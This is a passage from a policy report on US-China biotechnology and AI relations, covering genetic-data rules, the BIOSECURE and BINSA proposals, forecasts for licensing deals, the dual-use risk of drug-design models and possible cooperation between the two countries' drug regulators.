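| China's Decree 837 | In force since 1 July 2026 | Tightens control of Chinese companies' investments abroad, including through offshore holding companies |

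The American data programme applies once a transaction involves the genomes of more than 100 people. China's 2019 rules are stricter in one respect: they bar foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic samples themselves or sending them abroad, so an American company that wants to use them needs a Chinese partner. Each government is protecting its people's genetic data from the other, even though an AI trained on patients from both countries might find drugs that work for more people. Hospitals in each country could train a model in turn without moving the records, but the finished model could still reveal something about the patients.

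BINSA would cover more of the drug trade than BIOSECURE does. Greenberg Traurig points out that BINSA could require the government to review even a deal whose only purpose is to bring a Chinese invention to the United States. It would also put the Treasury in charge of those reviews while Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks.

Zercher, an analyst at the investment research company PitchBook, argues that restrictions like BIOSECURE are more likely to hurt American biotechnology than to slow China. The companies competing with China to invent new drugs are small ones that use Chinese manufacturers to save money. This is a good argument against a sudden cut-off but a weaker one against a gradual cut-off, because the 79 per cent figure is evidence of how dependent the industry has become as well as of how much the rules would cost.

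The deals will probably continue. Diederik Stadig of the bank ING expects only slightly fewer deals than there would be without the scrutiny (Zhang, *Cross-border biotech deals grow more complex as US targets China investment links*). ING forecasts $240 billion of Chinese licensing in 2026, up from $136 billion. Stadig thinks only the largest drug companies have the resources to handle the politics, so the rules may do more to exclude small American buyers than to stop the trade.

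### Medicines and poisons

The knowledge that helps scientists make safe medicines can also help people cause harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and co-authors reported that a model for designing drugs could also design toxic compounds. They made none of the compounds, and turning a design into a weapon would take much more work. But their result means that a joint drug programme could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones.

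Before the May summit, analysts named AI-designed biological weapons as a concern that Trump and Xi shared, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The proposed bans on AI-made biological weapons address this danger directly, but a drug programme would need its own precautions. Anyone could use the programme's models if it published them, so it could instead let approved scientists run them on secure computers and record their queries.

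The two countries could also begin with work that does not require sharing drug-design models or collections of genomes. Their drug regulators could agree on what a Chinese trial must show before the American regulator will rely on it, and use rentosertib's phase III trial as the first case. They would need to inspect the hospitals and check the patients' records. The House proposal to limit the use of Chinese trial data would make even this cooperation harder.
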